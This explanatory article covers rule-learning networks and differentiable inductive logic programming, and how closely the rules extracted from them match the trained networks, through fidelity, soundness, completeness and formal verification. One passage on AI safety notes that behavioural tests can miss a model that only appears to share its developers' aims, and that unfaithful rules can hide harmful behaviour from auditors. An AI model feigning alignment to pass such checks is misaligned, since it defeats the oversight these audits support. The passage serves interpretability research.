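# Differentiable logic and rule-learning networks, and whether their extracted rules match what they learned

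## What is a rule-learning network?

A rule-learning network is a neural network whose training is supposed to produce if-then rules, or a logic circuit, that a person can read. Like almost every other neural network, it learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to numerical weights in whatever direction reduces the error. While an ordinary network that predicts loan defaults ends up as a large collection of numbers, a rule-learning network for the same job should end up as something closer to "if income is below 20,000 and a payment is overdue, then refuse". These networks combine the rule language of logic programming with the training method of deep learning. The two fit together awkwardly, so the rules can differ from what the network learned.

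### Rules, facts and forward chaining

A rule has a body, which contains its conditions, and a head, which is its conclusion. Whenever every condition in the body is true, the head is true. Each condition or conclusion is an atom, which applies a predicate (a property or relation) to variables or named things. For example, `edge(X,Y)` and `edge(a,b)` are both atoms of the predicate `edge`. An atom without variables, such as `edge(a,b)`, is a fact.

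*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) gives a small example program. Its three facts describe the one-way edges of a graph, and its two rules define when one point is connected to another.

```
edge(a,b)     edge(b,c)     edge(c,a)

connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
```

The arrow points from the conditions to the conclusion, and the comma means "and". X is connected to Y if an edge leads from X to Y (the upper rule), or if an edge leads from X to some Z that is itself connected to Y (the lower rule). Together, the rules define the transitive closure of `edge`, the relation that holds between two points when a chain of edges of any length leads from the first to the second.

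Forward chaining is the procedure that works out what follows from such a program. It starts from the facts, looks for every way of putting named things in place of the variables so that a rule's body comes out true, and adds the corresponding heads to the stock of facts. Then it repeats. If S is the set of facts so far, one pass computes

```
next(S) = S ∪ { h : h ← b1,…,bm is an instance of a rule,
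                    and b1,…,bm are all in S }
```

On the graph above, the first pass adds `connected(a,b)`, `connected(b,c)` and `connected(c,a)`. The second adds `connected(a,c)`, because an edge leads from a to b and b is now connected to c, and adds `connected(b,a)` and `connected(c,b)` in the same way. The third adds `connected(a,a)`, `connected(b,b)` and `connected(c,c)`, because the loop leads from each point back to itself. The fourth adds nothing, so the procedure stops.

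The program is written in Datalog, as a finite set of if-then rules without function symbols. Forward chaining applies these rules to facts to derive new facts, and it must eventually stop because a finite list of named things allows only a finite number of possible facts. Function symbols could generate new names forever, such as `age(alice)`, `age(age(alice))` and so on, an example from *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020). Without function symbols, Datalog cannot express every computation, whereas full logic programming languages such as Prolog can.

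### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, learns rules from examples, whereas forward chaining uses rules to produce facts. An ILP task consists of background facts B, positive examples P and negative examples N. A solution is a set of rules R that, together with B, derives every example in P and none in N.

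Suppose, with Cropper and Dumančić, that Alice is happy while Bob, Claire and Dave are not. Alice and Bob are lego builders. Alice and Claire enjoy lego. The rule "lego builders are happy" wrongly derives that Bob is happy, and "people who enjoy lego are happy" wrongly derives the same of Claire. Only the rule with both conditions in its body passes. Harder tasks call for recursion and for predicates that nobody supplied. To learn which numbers are even from zero and the successor relation, a system can invent an auxiliary predicate for "two more than" and then use it recursively:

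```
even(X)    ← zero(X)
even(X)    ← even(Y), succ2(Y,X)
succ2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

This program works for numbers far larger than any in the examples, which is a large part of ILP's appeal. ILP's well-known weaknesses include a vast space of possible solutions and great sensitivity to noise, according to *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). If someone mislabels 7 as even, the correct program above no longer counts as a solution. Practical systems therefore accept a program that scores well, even if it doesn't fit every example. The ILP system Aleph, for instance, by default scores a rule set by the number of positive examples it derives minus the number of negative ones.

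### From choices to weights and back

Neural networks tolerate a few bad labels, which makes it appealing to train rules the same way. This is difficult because a rule either contains a condition or does not. Evans and Grefenstette start with this discrete form of inductive logic programming (ILP). They generate every rule that a template allows, attach an on/off flag to each, and look for a setting of the flags that solves the task. Twenty candidate rules already give about a million settings. Gradient descent cannot search these settings because it relies on how the error responds to a slight change in a parameter, and a flag can only be on or off.

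A relaxation gets round this by replacing the discrete choice with continuous weights. Take a network that is to learn a relation `link(X,Y)` with a single rule, whose body has room for one condition. There are two candidates, `edge(X,Y)` and `edge(Y,X)`. The network holds a raw score for each and passes the scores through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Say that the weights stand at 0.7 and 0.3. The relaxed model then computes

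```
link(X,Y) = 0.7 · edge(X,Y) + 0.3 · edge(Y,X)
```

where a true fact counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If the only fact is `edge(a,b)`, the model gives `link(a,b)` the value 0.7 and `link(b,a)` the value 0.3. Now suppose that the training data label `link(b,a)` as false. Raw scores of 0.85 and 0 produce the weights 0.7 and 0.3, and raising the 0.85 to 0.95 shifts the weights to about 0.72 and 0.28. The error on this example (its cross-entropy, the usual measure) falls from 0.36 to 0.33. That is the slope gradient descent needs.

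Suppose training stops with the weights at 0.7 and 0.3. Discretisation turns them into a definite choice, for instance by keeping the larger: `edge(X,Y)` stays and `edge(Y,X)` goes. Extraction, the name for any procedure that produces rules from a trained network, then writes the result down as

```
link(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
```

If any value above 0.5 counts as "true", the rule and the relaxed model agree about both `link(a,b)` and `link(b,a)`.

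But keeping the larger weight is only one convention. To obtain a readable program, Evans and Grefenstette keep everything with a probability above 0.1, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. (Their weights belong to pairs of whole rules, where the example has single conditions, but the principle carries over.) At 0.7 and 0.3 both candidates survive that threshold, and extraction yields two rules:

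```
link(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
link(X,Y) ← edge(Y,X)
```

These derive `link(b,a)`, to which the relaxed model assigns a value of 0.3. The same weights have produced two programs with different results, and one program's results also differ from the network's.

Keeping the larger weight is not always safe either. For example, we can add a fixed rule under which X reaches Y in two links, `two(X,Y) ← link(X,Z), link(Z,Y)`, and take `edge(a,b)` and `edge(b,c)` as the facts. Many relaxed models, including Evans and Grefenstette's, represent "and" by multiplication, so `two(a,c)` gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, just short of "true". The discrete program does derive `two(a,c)`. The disagreement is small here, but it grows with longer chains of reasoning because they multiply more numbers below one.

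It disappears if training drives the weights to exactly 1 and 0. Evans and Grefenstette report that, on tasks with error-free data, their system ends with all its weight on one option unless it gets stuck in a poor solution. Later designers have made the training itself push weights towards 1 and 0. *ANDRE* (2026), for example, describes a system that softly selects, negates or excludes each candidate predicate in a rule's body, with penalty terms that push those soft choices towards definite ones so that valid rules can be extracted.

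Gradients can also be combined with logic without relaxation. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists as a misconception the idea that the symbolic part of a system must be differentiable. One can leave a discrete solver as it is, estimate a learning signal from its answers, and send gradients only through the neural part that feeds it. The methods the paper describes mostly train a network to supply symbols to a reasoner, but when gradient descent has to learn the rules themselves, relaxation is the common choice.

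### Rules as the model and rules as a report

Evans and Grefenstette write that an ILP system's learned program is an explicit symbolic structure that "can be inspected, understood, and verified". In *Turning 30*, Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020) likewise reason that people can read the hypotheses an ILP system learns because they are logic programs. In a footnote, Evans and Grefenstette concede that programs become less readable as they grow and fill up with invented predicates, but they maintain, without citing a test there, that even a complicated program will be easier to understand than a large array of numbers.

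A classical ILP system produces only a program, so the promise of interpretability applies to that program. A neural network can be "interpretable" in two senses. In the first, the rules are the deployed model: someone discretises the weights, discards the continuous network and runs the resulting rules. In the second, the rules describe a continuous network that still makes the decisions. In the example, a company that deploys `link(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)` has a model that anyone can check. If it instead deploys the weights 0.7 and 0.3 and shows its customers the same rule, the rule is only a description of the model, and it fails on `two(a,c)`.

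Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes this distinction for machine learning in general. She calls a model interpretable if it provides its own explanation, whereas an "explanation" of a black box is a second model that imitates the first. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. She also argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. Replacing the original is practical for rule-learning networks because a computer can run the extracted rules directly, so anyone who believes the rules match the network perfectly can deploy them instead. If the network scores better than its extracted rules on the same test data, the two must differ on some of those cases.

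A rule can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a rule that mentions race could copy the model's predictions quite well, even though the model never uses race.

Fidelity, or how closely the rules reproduce the network's outputs, is also separate from whether the rules are true of the world, and experiments on "rule quality" do not always make clear which they measure. For *DRUM* (2019), a system that learns rules about family relations and similar data, human annotators read ranked lists of rules and marked the first that looked wrong. Neural LP, the earlier system from *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017), gave high confidence to a rule that fails such a check, which says that B is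 A's son whenever B is A's brother. The rule is false, but it may accurately describe what the network learned, in which case it is the rule an inspector would most want to see. Readability is also a separate question, since a faithful and correct rule set can run to thousands of lines.

In AI safety, the value of inspecting rules depends on whether they are the model itself or only a report on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, and warn that behavioural tests alone can miss a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Readable architectures are one proposed remedy. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents models that are interpretable by design as a possibly more practical route to auditable AI, provided that the constraints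 do not reduce capability too much. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the most ambitious version of the rules-as-model claim. They want to turn what networks learn into code that carries a machine-checkable proof of its own safety, and they expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network. When rules are only a report, they can give false assurance. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that plausible explanations do not make a model safer if it reaches its answers for other reasons. An auditor may find no rule that permits a harmful action even though the continuous network permits it.

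The main families of rule-learning network differ in whether their rules are the model itself or a report on it. Differentiable inductive logic programming trains weights over candidate logical rules, and the surviving rules are meant to be the learned program, although Evans and Grefenstette computed their validation error by running the learned weights. Knowledge-graph rule learners predict missing facts in large stores of facts by weighting chains of relations. Their rules are usually reports; *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* describes its own as a way of "visualizing" the trained model. Neural logic machines carry out steps that resemble rule application inside small neural networks, so any rules later recovered from them are also reports. Logic-gate networks learn which elementary operation, such as AND or XOR, each node should perform, and the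 circuit left once those choices are fixed is the model that runs. Rule networks for tabular data learn conditions on columns such as age or income and combine them into if-then rules, which their designers generally present as the classifier itself.

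## How is the match between rules and network measured?

Researchers usually measure how well extracted rules match a network by running both on the same inputs and counting how often the outputs agree. The percentage of matching outputs is called the rules' fidelity. A stricter test requires agreement on every possible input, which normally has to be proved mathematically.

### Fidelity, soundness and completeness

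Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines fidelity alongside accuracy. Write f_N(x) for the network's output on an input x, f_R(x) for the rules' output and h(x) for the correct answer. On a test set X,

```
fidelity = 1 − Prob{ x in X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x) }
accuracy = 1 − Prob{ x in X : f_R(x) ≠ h(x) }
```

A stand-in for a network can match the network closely but predict real outcomes poorly. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear formula that imitates a network trained to predict medical insurance costs. The formula scored 0.9186 for its match with the network, where 1 is perfect, but did less well at predicting the actual costs.

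Zhou's formulas suit a classifier, which gives every input a label. Many rule-learning networks instead take a set of facts and predict further facts, so their rules can derive too much or too little. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, define a separate property for each of these failures. Let D be a dataset (a finite set of facts), T_M(D) the facts that the network M predicts from it, and T_R(D) the facts that the rules R derive from it. Then

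```
R is sound for M      if  T_R(D) ⊆ T_M(D)  for every dataset D
R is complete for M   if  T_M(D) ⊆ T_R(D)  for every dataset D
R is faithful to M    if  R is both sound and complete for M
```

Sound rules never derive a fact that the network would not predict, and complete rules never miss a fact that it would.

Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, illustrate this with a network that suggests diagnoses. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis. She has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. From these facts the network predicts that Alice has flu. Now consider two rules that someone might extract:

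```
diagnose(X,Y) ← hasSymptom(X,Z), indicativeOf(Z,Y)

diagnose(X,Y) ← hasSymptom(X,Z), indicativeOf(Z,Y),
                contact(X,W), diagnose(W,Y)
```

The shorter rule is unsound because it also derives that Alice has tuberculosis, which the network does not predict. The longer rule derives only that she has the flu. If the extracted rules derived nothing about Alice, they would be incomplete, and her doctor would have no explanation for the network's prediction.

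These definitions are demanding because they cover every dataset. The longer rule fits the network perfectly on Alice's data. But if Alice had also met a tuberculosis patient, the rule would derive tuberculosis as well, and it would be unsound if the network did not predict that.

Other authors use the same words differently. In the definitions collected by *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), "completeness" is the share of input examples that the rules cover, so rules can be complete even if they get every example wrong. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, avoids "fidelity" and "completeness" because authors often use them to mean agreement with the training data rather than with the network.

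### Rule extraction before rule-learning networks

Researchers were extracting rules from ordinary neural networks long before they built networks for the purpose. Zhou traces the work to the late 1980s, when Gallant devised a way to extract rules from a simple network. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classifies the methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods extract rules from each unit and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two. The survey also sets out four criteria for judging the extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility (measured by the number of rules and conditions) and consistency, which requires that rules from different training sessions classify the test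 examples alike.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, a pedagogical method that turns a network into a decision tree. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom amounts to a rule. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples lower in the tree because fewer of them satisfy all the conditions on a path. TREPAN generates more by drawing random feature values that satisfy those conditions, and uses the network to label them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing a split. To decide which branch to grow next, it estimates the share of inputs that reach each branch and multiplies it by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree.

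Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 internal nodes because they expected that in some domains only a very large tree would match the network closely. On test data, the trees' predictions matched their networks' 95.9% of the time for congressional voting records, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for protein-coding DNA and 85.7% for promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins.

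The promoter results show why accuracy is a poor substitute for fidelity. The network was right on 90.6% of the examples and the tree on 87.6%, a gap of only 3 percentage points, but they disagreed on 14.3%. With only two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The network alone was right on 8.65% of the examples and the tree alone on 5.65%, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the accuracy scores.

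Zhou argues that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When a network misclassifies an example, the rules can either reproduce the mistake, which lowers their accuracy, or correct it, which lowers their fidelity. At 100% fidelity, the rules are exactly as accurate as the network. Zhou therefore separates two aims. Someone who extracts rules using a network wants an accurate, readable classifier, treats the network only as a tool for getting one, and should ignore fidelity. Someone who extracts rules for a network wants to understand it and should ignore accuracy. For this second aim, rules that outperform the network are a problem because they no longer describe it. The two aims correspond closely to the two roles of rules in rule-learning networks, where the rules may be the deployed model or a description of it.

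### Why 98% agreement can mean nothing

Suppose a network is given 1,000 candidate facts and predicts 20 of them. An empty rule set derives nothing, so it agrees with the network on the 980 facts the network does not predict. Its fidelity is 98%, even though it explains none of the network's predictions.

A better rule set might derive 15 facts, 12 of which the network also predicts. It misses 8 of the network's predictions and derives 3 facts that the network does not predict, so the two disagree on 11 candidates. Its fidelity is 98.9%, less than one percentage point above that of the empty set, although it derives 60% of the network's predictions.

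| Rule set | Agreement on all 1,000 | Share of the network's predictions that the rules derive | Share of the derived facts that the network predicts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derives nothing | 98.0% | 0 of 20 | – | 0 |
| Derives 15 facts | 98.9% | 12 of 20 | 12 of 15 | 0.68 |
| Derives all 1,000 | 2.0% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 1,000 | 0 |

The two middle columns measure completeness and soundness on this one dataset. A reader needs both, because rules can be sound just by deriving nothing, or complete just by deriving everything.

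Cohen's kappa combines the two directions in a single number by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If a network predicts 2% of the candidates and a rule set derives none of them, the two would agree on 98% by chance alone, so the empty rule set has a kappa of exactly zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that describe how certain large networks classify table rows. It accepts a rule as faithful only if kappa is at least 0.8, which the middle rule set would not reach.

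Knowledge graphs make the imbalance far worse. A graph with 1,000 people has a million candidate facts for the relation `parent`, and a network will predict only a tiny fraction of them. Tena Cucala and colleagues therefore left out the unpredicted facts when they tested Neural LP. They set the extraction threshold so that the rules were certain to be sound, then divided the number of facts the rules derived by the number the network predicted. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the similar remedy of calculating fidelity separately for each class when a classifier has one rare class.

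### Fidelity scores in recent studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report fidelity for several kinds of network, though they count different things. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) extracts rules from networks that assign topics to scientific articles linked by citations. On the Cora dataset, 77 rules reproduced 90.7% of the network's outputs, while 318 rules from an earlier method, LogicXGNN, reproduced 78.6%. On PubMed, 31 rules reproduced 99.9%, while LogicXGNN's 153 rules reproduced 69.7%.

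These are high scores for small rule sets, but the rules cannot replace the network, because nobody can apply them to a new article without first running it. For each article, Cavalcante and Rocha compute a minimal set of words that is enough to fix the network's prediction. Each condition in a rule tests whether a given word belongs to that set. Some of the fidelity may also come from the conditions themselves, because the choice of words already depends on the class the network predicted.

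*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) identifies another flaw in earlier fidelity scores, which can measure a formula that users never see. Some methods for explaining graph networks first write a formula over hidden features and then illustrate each feature with a fragment of an actual graph. One of these methods, GraphTrail, reports 66% fidelity on a dataset of molecules, but that score is for the hidden formula. Geng and colleagues found that none of the molecular fragments GraphTrail shows to users were chemically valid, and none matched anything in the dataset. They propose measuring fidelity on the explanation in its final form. Under their measure, an explanation makes a definite prediction only if the rule for exactly one class is satisfied.

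When a network outputs a probability, one can also compare its probabilities with the stand-in's. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built simplified copies of 32 clinical models purely by querying them. The experiment shows which models are hard to describe from outside, although the copies were not rule sets. Copies of neural networks were the least accurate, off by an average of 0.269 in log-odds, enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into about 57%. For two of the networks, access to the weights improved the match only slightly, raising R² (where 1 is perfect) from 0.947 to 0.951.

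### Testing beyond the usual inputs

A fidelity score measured on data that resembles the training set provides little evidence about how well the rules match the network on other inputs. *NeuroRule* (2026) describes rule sets evolved to imitate neural networks on three clinical benchmarks. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the networks on familiar data but more accurate on data from outside the training distribution. This is good for someone who wants an accurate classifier, but it also means that the rules and networks disagree on some unfamiliar patients. The experiment measured accuracy rather than agreement, so they could disagree more often than the accuracy scores suggest, as happened with TREPAN on the promoter dataset.

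A tester can also search for inputs on which the rules and the network disagree. One such input refutes a claim of perfect fidelity, and anyone can check it by running both. Finding none is weaker evidence. If 3,000 randomly drawn inputs produce no disagreement, the tester can be about 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs drawn in the same way. This bound does not apply to inputs chosen differently, such as those an attacker would pick.

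A rule can match all of a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* therefore adds an intervention test. The test disrupts parts of the network that the rule does not mention, for instance by evening out the attention weights in all layers but one, and checks whether the rule still matches the network's outputs. If it doesn't, the network was relying on something the rule leaves out.

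### Proof over all inputs

Only a proof can establish that a rule holds for a network on every input. Wurm shows that checking this is co-NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation and for simple Boolean networks. A failing input is quick to verify once found, but no known method can quickly confirm in all cases that none exists.

The proof builds a network from a logical formula. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network outputs exactly 1 if the inputs encode a way of making the formula true, and less than 1 otherwise. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when nothing makes the formula true. A fast general method for checking rules could then also be used to decide quickly whether such formulas have solutions, which is one of the standard hard problems in computer science.

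At least one attempt to verify extracted rules came before Wurm's, though Wurm reports knowing of none. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) introduced validity interval analysis, and Craven and Shavlik credit Thrun with showing how it can verify a rule against a network.

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and some networks are much easier to check. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) studies graph networks in which adding facts never removes a prediction. To test the rule `link(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)` on such a network, one checks whether it predicts `link(a,b)` from the single fact `edge(a,b)`, and `link(a,a)` from the single fact `edge(a,a)`. If it passes both checks, the rule is sound on every dataset, because any dataset to which the rule applies contains one of these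 two patterns.

*NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method that converts an entire network into a list of rules, so the list has 100% fidelity by construction. Shortening the list lowers fidelity, but the first few rules account for most of it. However, Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that some Neural LP models have no faithful Datalog program, and Wang and colleagues prove the same for DRUM.

### Stability across runs

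Stability is the extent to which repeating the procedure gives the same rules. Researchers can run the extractor again on the same network, which tests the extractor, or first retrain the network from a different random seed (the number that determines its starting weights), which tests training and extraction together.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an experiment of the simpler kind, in which researchers trained models to follow decision rules chosen in advance and then had a language-model-based agent try to recover each rule. The agent recovered a one-condition rule, answering "yes" for any car from 2010 or earlier, in all five runs. When the rule was a tree of conditions on fuel economy, interior and horsepower, the agent produced rules that varied in content and accuracy from run to run. A single extraction from that model would not have shown this variation.

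Retraining is harder to interpret, because two networks with different seeds may have learned different things, in which case faithful rules should differ too. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, instead found similar rules for networks that behaved differently. Liu trained eight networks on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and summarised each one's behaviour as a set of rules. The rule sets had an average overlap of 0.56 (the number of rules two sets share, divided by the number of distinct rules across both). Yet on fresh states the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which Liu could not distinguish from chance. The study has a single author and covers two tasks, and Liu warns that the coarse division of each measurement into four bins may affect all the results.

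Liu also ran into a problem unrelated to seeds. The networks picked actions partly at random during training but always took their highest-rated action at deployment. On one task, choosing at random among rules built from the training actions worked better than using the most confident rule. Rebuilding the rules from deployment behaviour reversed that result, so rules can only be faithful to the version of a network they were extracted from.

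### Ratings and precision

Tena Cucala and colleagues observe that researchers usually judge extracted rules "just by manual inspection". A person who inspects a rule can judge whether it is plausible, but not whether the network follows it. Many doctors would find a rule that connects a fever with tuberculosis plausible, yet it is unsound for the network in Wang and colleagues' example. Selecting rules because they look sensible would also discard any false rule that the network follows.

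Precision is a subtler source of confusion because it can be calculated against either the data or the network. A rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying its body in which its head is also true. If a rule derives ten facts, of which nine are true in the data and three are predicted by the network, its precision is 90% against the data and 30% against the network. Only the 30% is relevant to fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* lists precision among the ways of expressing a single rule's fidelity, which is reasonable as long as it is calculated against the network's predictions. The same review notes that some authors calculate per-class "fidelity" from the true labels, which measures accuracy.

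### When approximate agreement is enough

These standards may be too strict. Craven and Shavlik considered trees with 86% to 96% fidelity close approximations, and for some purposes they are. A scientist who wants to know which features a network has learned to use can treat the rules as hypotheses and test them separately. A developer looking for obvious faults can learn a lot from a rule that holds in most cases. Anyone who deploys the rules in place of the network needs them to be accurate, whatever their fidelity.

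Approximation is less adequate for explaining individual decisions because, as Rudin points out, the user does not know which explanations are wrong. This can even depend on an arbitrary choice between rule sets, since two sets that each differ from the network on 5% of cases can differ from each other on 10%. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) documents this with neural copies of networks trained on US census data, where two high-fidelity copies could give conflicting predictions for up to 10% of individuals.

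Fidelity is least adequate when someone needs to rule out a rare event. If a network approves a forbidden payment in one case out of 1,000, rules that never approve one can still have 99.9% fidelity. Wang and colleagues say formal guarantees matter most in safety-critical uses and legal compliance. To show that a network never approves a forbidden payment, an auditor needs complete rules, because only then does the absence of a rule approving such a payment mean that the network cannot approve one. The auditor also needs a rule to be sound before relying on it to guarantee what the network will do.

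## How does differentiable inductive logic programming learn rules?

Differentiable inductive logic programming starts from a list of readable rules and uses gradient descent to choose among them. Evans and Grefenstette's version, ∂ILP, generates every rule that fits a template, gives a weight to each possible pair of rules, applies all the pairs at once using a softened form of forward chaining, and adjusts the weights until the conclusions match the examples. The rules are ordinary Datalog from the start, and only the weights change. Whether the final program matches the network therefore depends on how the weight is distributed among the pairs after training.

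### Templates and candidate rules

The user first writes a template, which allows two rules for each predicate the system has to learn. Every rule body has exactly two conditions. For each rule, the template sets how many extra variables the body may introduce and whether the body may use predicates the system is still learning. It also lists any invented predicates and fixes T, the number of forward-chaining steps. The limits of two rules and two conditions do not reduce expressive power, because invented predicates can hold whatever does not fit.

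The system then generates every rule that fits, except rules that contain named objects, rules with a head variable that never appears in the body, rules whose head also appears in the body, and repeats of a rule with its conditions in another order.

Evans and Grefenstette work through an example with four points in a row. With the predicates renamed to match the earlier examples, the facts are `edge(a,b)`, `edge(b,c)` and `edge(c,d)`, and the system has to learn `connected` from six positive and ten negative examples. One rule may use only `edge` and no extra variable, which leaves 8 candidates. The other must use `connected` and may introduce one extra variable, which leaves 58. Any of the 8 can go with any of the 58, so there are 464 candidate programs. The pair that solves the task is the definition of `connected` from the earlier graph example, with one rule for a direct edge and a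 recursive rule for longer routes. (The system writes `edge(X,Y)` twice in the direct-edge rule to fill both places.)

∂ILP keeps a raw score for each of the 464 pairs and turns the scores into weights with a single softmax. An earlier version weighted each rule separately, which would take 66 numbers here. Evans and Grefenstette reluctantly abandoned it because it got stuck in poor solutions on harder tasks. When two rules shared a head predicate, that version also lost information by keeping only the larger of their values for each fact.

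### Soft forward chaining

Every possible fact has a value between 0 and 1. Background facts start at 1 and all others at 0. One step of soft forward chaining changes a fact's value from x to a new value as follows:

```
body value  =  product of the values of the two conditions
rule value  =  largest body value over all choices of Z
pair value  =  larger of the pair's two rule values
y           =  sum over all pairs of (weight × pair value)
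new value   =  x + y − x·y
```

The last line is the probabilistic sum, which gives the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. Evans and Grefenstette first tried taking the larger of x and y, but that interfered with the flow of gradients.

Suppose that, partway through training, the correct pair above has a weight of 0.7. Another pair has the remaining 0.3. It contains the same recursive rule, but its other rule runs backwards: `connected(X,Y) ← edge(Y,X)`. Three steps give these values:

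| Fact | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `connected(a,b)` | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.98 | true |
| `connected(a,c)` | 0 | 0.70 | 0.97 | true |
| `connected(a,d)` | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | true |
| `connected(b,a)` | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | false |

The bottom row shows a side effect of the probabilistic sum. The backwards pair derives `connected(b,a)` again at every step, which raises the fact's value from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51, and then to 0.51 + 0.3 − 0.153 = 0.657. This false fact exceeds 0.5 by the second step, even though the pair has less than a third of the weight.

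After T steps, the network treats each value p as the probability that the fact is true. It compares p with the label λ, which is 1 or 0, using the cross-entropy

```
loss = − λ·log(p) − (1 − λ)·log(1 − p)
```

For `connected(b,a)`, the loss is −log(1 − 0.657), or 1.07. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, the value would be 0.39 and the loss 0.49. Gradient descent moves the weights in that direction. In the experiments, it took 6,000 small steps, each using a random sample of the examples.

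### Reading off the program

When one pair has all the weight and every background fact is either true or false, all values stay at 0 or 1. Multiplication then acts exactly as "and", the probabilistic sum acts exactly as "or", and soft forward chaining becomes ordinary forward chaining. By construction, the extracted program and the network must therefore agree if both run for T steps.

The limit on steps still matters. Three steps are enough for four points in a row, but if the row had a fifth point, e, the program run to completion would derive `connected(a,e)`, while a three-step network would give it a value of 0. In the terms defined earlier, the program would then be unsound for the network, even though the program is right. Using the network on larger data requires raising T.

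When several pairs share the weight, the outcome depends on the convention for extracting rules. The table shows how many of the example's 16 possible facts each version accepts, with a cut-off of 0.5 for the network. Where two counts in the same row are equal, the two versions accept the same facts.

| Weights | Network after three steps | Program from the heaviest pair | Program from every pair above 0.1 |
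|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the heaviest pair gives the correct definition of `connected` but misses half of what the network predicts. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, the heaviest pair matches the network, but the 0.1 threshold that Evans and Grefenstette use gives a program with six conclusions too many. The heaviest pair becomes less reliable as the number of steps increases. If a fact follows directly from a pair of weight w and from no other, its value after T steps is 1 − (1 − w)^T, so a pair with a weight of 0.1 can push a fact past 0.5 in seven steps. The threshold can also exclude too many pairs. If eleven pairs that make the same correct predictions share the weight equally, none of them reaches 0.1 and the extracted program is empty.

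Evans and Grefenstette measure how spread out the weights are using their entropy, which is zero when one pair has all the weight. When the data contain no errors, the weight normally settles on one pair. Together with the argument from construction, this is good evidence that the extracted program matches the model on those tasks, up to T steps. The evidence is indirect, because Evans and Grefenstette tested the weighted network and do not report running the extracted programs alongside it.

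### Success on the symbolic tasks

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks involving arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. They trained it 200 times on each task, starting from different random weights, and counted a run as a success if its mean squared error on new data was below 0.0001. Every run succeeded on 11 tasks, and between 92% and 97% succeeded on four more. Runs succeeded less often on the other five. Seventy percent learned `uncle`, about half learned whether a point in a graph is next to a red one, and just under half learned even numbers by inventing a "plus two" relation. The lowest rates were for numbers divisible by five (14%, although the paper's text gives 30%) and by three (10%).

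The task with divisibility by three shows why some tasks are so hard. The system saw only the numbers from 0 to 6 and had to invent two predicates, here renamed for readability:

```
fizz(X)     ← zero(X)
fizz(X)     ← fizz(Y), plus3(Y,X)
plus3(X,Y)  ← succ(X,Z), plus2(Z,Y)
plus2(X,Y)  ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

These rules are of little use without one another, so a random start rarely leads to all of them. For divisibility by five, Evans and Grefenstette supplied the results of `plus2` and `plus3` as background facts and left the system to invent "plus five".

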